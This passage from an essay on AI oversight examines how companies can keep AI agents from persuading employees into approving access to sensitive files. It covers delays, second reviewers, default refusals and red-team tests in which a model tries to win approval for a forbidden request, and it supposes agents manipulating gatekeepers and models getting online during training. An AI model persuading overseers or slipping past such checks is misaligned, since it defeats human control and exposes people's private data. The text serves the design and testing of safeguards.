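A delay is meant to remove the pressure of a deadline. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts assessing pathology images moved about halfway from their own first estimate towards the AI's advice, and the advice influenced them more under time pressure. This supports giving people time, but the study didn't test whether a pause undoes pressure already applied. The 30-second wait in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues delayed the advice rather than the decision. An hour is therefore a guess at a delay long enough for the employee to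 check the facts and short enough that people don't look for a way round it.

The delay will do little if the agent can keep sending messages in the meantime. It will also hold up some requests that really are urgent, so the company needs someone on call who can apply the same criteria faster. An agent could avoid the delay by never mentioning a deadline, but that wouldn't weaken the procedure, because the agent would also have given up urgency as an argument.

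### A colleague who can stop an approval but not overturn a refusal

The colleague in step 6 hasn't heard the agent's case, so the agent can't have persuaded them with it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to have such a colleague also settle doubtful cases, including those where the employee wants to refuse.

One paper reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting fake videos. In its preferred arrangement, a person and an AI judge each case independently, and a second person decides if the two disagree. Over all cases, this was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice.

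When the AI was wrong, however, it did about 12 points worse. People who had answered correctly before seeing wrong advice kept their answer 80% of the time. A second person who had seen neither the advice nor the first answer rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time.

The second person wasn't more gullible. The first had already got the case right, whereas the second was starting afresh, often on a case that was hard for people and machines alike. But the result matters for anyone who lets a fresh colleague overrule a refusal. Suppose one treats every disagreement with the AI in these data as a refused request. In 100 cases:

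- The first person would refuse about 21 requests that the AI was right about and 13 that it was wrong about.
- The second person would side with the AI in 71% of the 21, which rescues about 15 good requests.
- The second person would also side with it in 53% of the 13, which lets through about 7 bad ones.

Letting the colleague overrule refusals is therefore worthwhile only if a bad approval does less than about twice as much harm as a wrongful refusal. That may well be true for diagnosing skin lesions, but it isn't for a directory full of passwords and salaries, where the colleague should be able to overrule approvals but not refusals. The exact ratio is uncertain for an AI that tries to persuade people, because none of the AIs in these data did.

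The main drawback is the time it takes from the colleague. Berger's arrangement needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. A company could reserve this step for requests that reach outside the project folder.

### Refusing quietly and approving by name

In most permission systems, a hurried employee can dismiss the prompt by clicking "allow". If requests instead expire when nobody responds, an employee who ignores one doesn't give the agent access to the files. The employee also doesn't have to refuse the agent directly or give a reason that it could dispute.

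Hospital staff often prefer to raise concerns indirectly. *Effectiveness of an Immersive Virtual Reality Simulation Speak-Up Training Program* cites a systematic review in which East Asian nurses in strongly hierarchical hospitals preferred formal reporting systems to confronting somebody directly. In a hospital, a report can arrive too late to help the patient. If an AI agent's requests are refused by default, the delay holds up work, but the files stay closed. This argument rests on how the two situations differ, and no experiment described here has compared the two defaults for an AI agent's requests.

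Defaults also make records harder to interpret. In Fogliato's study, about three quarters of the radiologists' probability estimates were 0%, the slider's starting value. Most of the findings were absent, but some radiologists may not have moved the slider. A company should record separately whether an employee refused a request or let it lapse, so that it can tell whether the employee considered the request.

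Each approval should carry the name of the person who gave it. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) proposes that, in safety-critical work, an identified and authorised person must record their acceptance of an AI's output before anyone uses it. The paper acknowledges the rule's limits: "Human authority does not imply human correctness". But the signature shows who decided, so the company can ask what they checked.

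It is less certain that putting a name on a form also makes people more careful. The best evidence is still the Utrecht experiment on legal liability, which is a much more serious consequence. However, a name on a form is also less likely to make employees refuse harmless requests.

### Training people to speak up

A company might prefer to train employees to challenge the agent rather than change its permission prompts. The usual model is aviation, where *crew resource management* trains flight crews to use everyone's knowledge and teaches junior pilots to question a captain. After a 2009 crash in which a first officer didn't press the captain to abandon a troubled landing approach, US investigators recommended adding role-play or simulator exercises in assertiveness, the Flight Safety Foundation reports.

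Medicine has borrowed the idea. *Intraoperative Tension Pneumothorax in a Trauma Patient*, a training case for anaesthesia residents, describes a "two-challenge rule". A doctor who gets no response to a concern repeats it and makes sure the other person has heard it. If that fails, the doctor uses stronger set phrases, such as "This is a safety issue", or goes to a supervisor.

The evidence that such training prevents accidents is surprisingly thin, even in aviation:

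- O’Connor, Jones and colleagues (2012) found that US naval aviators knew the material and thought it useful, but found no good evidence that it had affected the rate of mishaps.
- *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006) reviewed 28 accounts from aviation and other industries. Trainees generally liked the courses, but the effects on learning and behaviour were mixed, and the reviewers couldn't establish any effect on safety.
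- Havinga, de Boer and colleagues (2017), in *How Did Crew Resource Management Take-Off Outside of the Cockpit?*, found no clear link to safety in shipping, nuclear power, oil and gas, or air traffic control, mostly because the evaluations were weak.

Serious accidents are rare, so a useful course could easily have no visible effect on accident rates. Experiments that measure speaking up directly would be more sensitive, but aviation researchers have run few of them. *Investigating voice in action teams* found 26 studies of speaking up, only two of them from aviation, and both were surveys in which crew members reported their own behaviour.

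Medical researchers have done more experiments. In the Boston study, a randomised trial, 35 practising anaesthesiologists took a 50-minute workshop before a simulated emergency and 36 took it afterwards. The workshop made no significant difference in any of the three situations that called for speaking up. The trial was too small to reliably detect an improvement of 20 percentage points, but *Simulation-based education to train learners to "speak up" in the clinical environment* (Oner, Fisher and Atallah, 2018), a randomised trial with nurses, also found no difference in speaking-up scores.

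O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020), in *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, reviewed 14 attempts to help healthcare staff speak up and found mixed results. In one, by Pian-Smith and colleagues, anaesthesiologists did improve after a workshop much like Boston's. But the researchers had told participants that they would get opportunities to practise speaking up, so they knew what to look for. An employee who doesn't know that a particular request is a test is in a situation closer to the Boston trial.

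Training can supplement the procedure but shouldn't replace any of its steps. It also needs changing for AI. Under the two-challenge rule, people challenge twice and then go to somebody else, but a gatekeeper can stop an AI agent by doing nothing, and challenging it twice would only give it two chances to reply. The useful part of the rule is going to somebody else, which employees could practise with realistic requests. They would need to repeat the exercise, since the benefit of security warnings faded in Bullée's experiments.

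### Testing the procedure on staff

The company can test the procedure by having a model try to defeat it. A senior manager should authorise the test in writing and decide beforehand what the model may say, who can stop the test and who will see individual results. Staff should know that such tests happen but not when. The home directory used in the test should contain only fake salaries and passwords, so that a wrong approval does no harm.

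During ordinary work, the model then makes a request that breaks the criteria and does its best to get it approved. The testers should give some employees the same request without any argument. If those employees approve it as often as the others do, the problem is inattention, which protection against persuasion won't solve.

To compare the new procedure with ordinary permission prompts, the company should assign employees to one or the other at random. If the true compliance rates were 30% and 10%, it would need about 60 people in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference.

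Showing that compliance is rare takes a different calculation. If the true compliance rate is 5% and employees decide independently, the chance that 59 employees all refuse is 0.95 to the power of 59, or 4.8%. With 58 employees it is 5.1%. So the company needs at least 59 trials, all ending in refusal, to conclude with 95% confidence that the compliance rate is below 5%. This limit is one-sided, meaning that it bounds only how high the rate could be. The upper end of the usual two-sided interval would be about 6%. If one employee complies, the company needs 93 trials to reach the same conclusion, and if two comply, it needs 124.

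Even a good procedure may fail this test. If the true approval rate is 2%, the chance of 59 refusals in a row is only about 30%. A single approval is therefore a reason to find out what happened and run more trials before deciding whether to abandon the procedure.

The trials also have to be independent. Testing one careful employee 59 times shows only that this employee is careful. If the first person tested warns the rest of the office, the other 58 refusals mean little. A company with twelve gatekeepers can't test 59 people independently, so it would have to pool its results with other companies that use the same procedure.

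An agent that can try repeatedly needs a stricter standard. If two approvers each have an advisory model and decide independently, the rates from Wachowiak's experiment imply that both would approve about 9% of bad requests (9.24% before rounding). Over ten independent attempts:

- The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − 0.0924, or 0.9076.
- The chance that all ten fail is 0.9076 to the power of 10, or about 0.38.
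- The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.38, or about 62%.

To keep the chance of at least one success in ten attempts below 5%, the success rate for a single attempt would have to be about 0.5%, and showing that would take 585 refusals in a row. Limiting the attempts is much easier. If the agent can ask only twice before a manager looks at the case, the same 9% rate per attempt gives it about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once.

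Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, but the test can avoid assuming that they are by treating each employee's whole series of attempts as one trial. The model gets as many attempts as the procedure allows, and the employee counts as complying if any of them succeeds. If 59 employees are tested this way and none complies, the result puts the chance that a series succeeds below 5%.

A procedure that blocked everything would pass all these tests, so the company also needs to plant honest requests that meet the criteria and count how many of them employees refuse. If they refuse 10 of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the wrongful refusal rate is about 5% to 18%. The company should also count delays and workarounds. If employees start pasting whole documents into the agent's chat window because the form is too slow, the files are no safer than before.

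### What AI companies do now

OpenAI's current safeguards for its own models rely partly on steps that don't depend on a person the model could persuade. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers models from training to release. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that OpenAI trains these models without an internet connection and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online.

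Other steps still depend on people. OpenAI can halt the output of its research models within 35 seconds of an instruction, but that doesn't include the time people spend deciding whether to give the instruction, which is when a persuasive model, or a colleague it has convinced, would influence them. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

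This kind of review can use a form and criteria like those in the coding example. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration. Written evidence is easier to check than a conversation, but how well it protects against manipulation depends on whether reviewers can confirm the facts without relying on the model under review.

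THE Journal reported in September 2026 that Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models ranks human control above finishing a task, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. A coding agent that followed this code would report the missing template and stop. But a gatekeeper matters most when the agent doesn't follow its code, and Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also tracks "harmful manipulation", which it defines as distorting people's behaviour or beliefs "at scale". One employee who gives away a directory could do serious damage, but this is a smaller event than that definition suggests.

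A laboratory could measure how its own reviewers would do by running the exercise with 59 refusals and planting a request to move a model to the next stage or to cancel a halt. The AI developers' persuasion tests discussed earlier can't measure this.

### Whether people should be the last barrier

One objection to such a procedure is that if people are so easy to persuade, or so inattentive, the safety of the files shouldn't depend on them. Anthropic's move from permission prompts to an automated check fits this reasoning.

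Experiments on difficult questions support the objection too. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, the ones a company would most want to pass to a person. The AI was wrong on 76 of them. Participants who saw its output adopted its wrong answers more often than not. One form of AI help raised participants' accuracy by 17 percentage points on questions the AI had got right, but did not significantly change it on those the AI had got wrong. The result is a reason not to expect much from human review, but it isn't evidence that review does harm.

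For the home directory, the objection is largely right. The company should run the agent in an environment that doesn't contain the salary spreadsheet, so that persuading the employee can't give the agent access to it. Most of the procedure's strength also comes from steps that leave the employee little to be persuaded about, such as a form that rejects any request without a file name.

But somebody has to decide what the environment contains and when to make an exception. Removing the employee from the approval step leaves those decisions to whoever configures the automated check, and an agent, or a colleague the agent has convinced, can try to persuade that person instead. Automated checkers can also be persuaded, as the persuasion experiments on language models showed. Some relevant facts aren't in any file. The employee may know that a colleague has asked for their contract to stay private,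 or can ask them in person.

Moving the decision has one advantage. An administrator can set the limits without time pressure, before the agent has asked for anything, and can consult the people whose salaries are in the spreadsheet.
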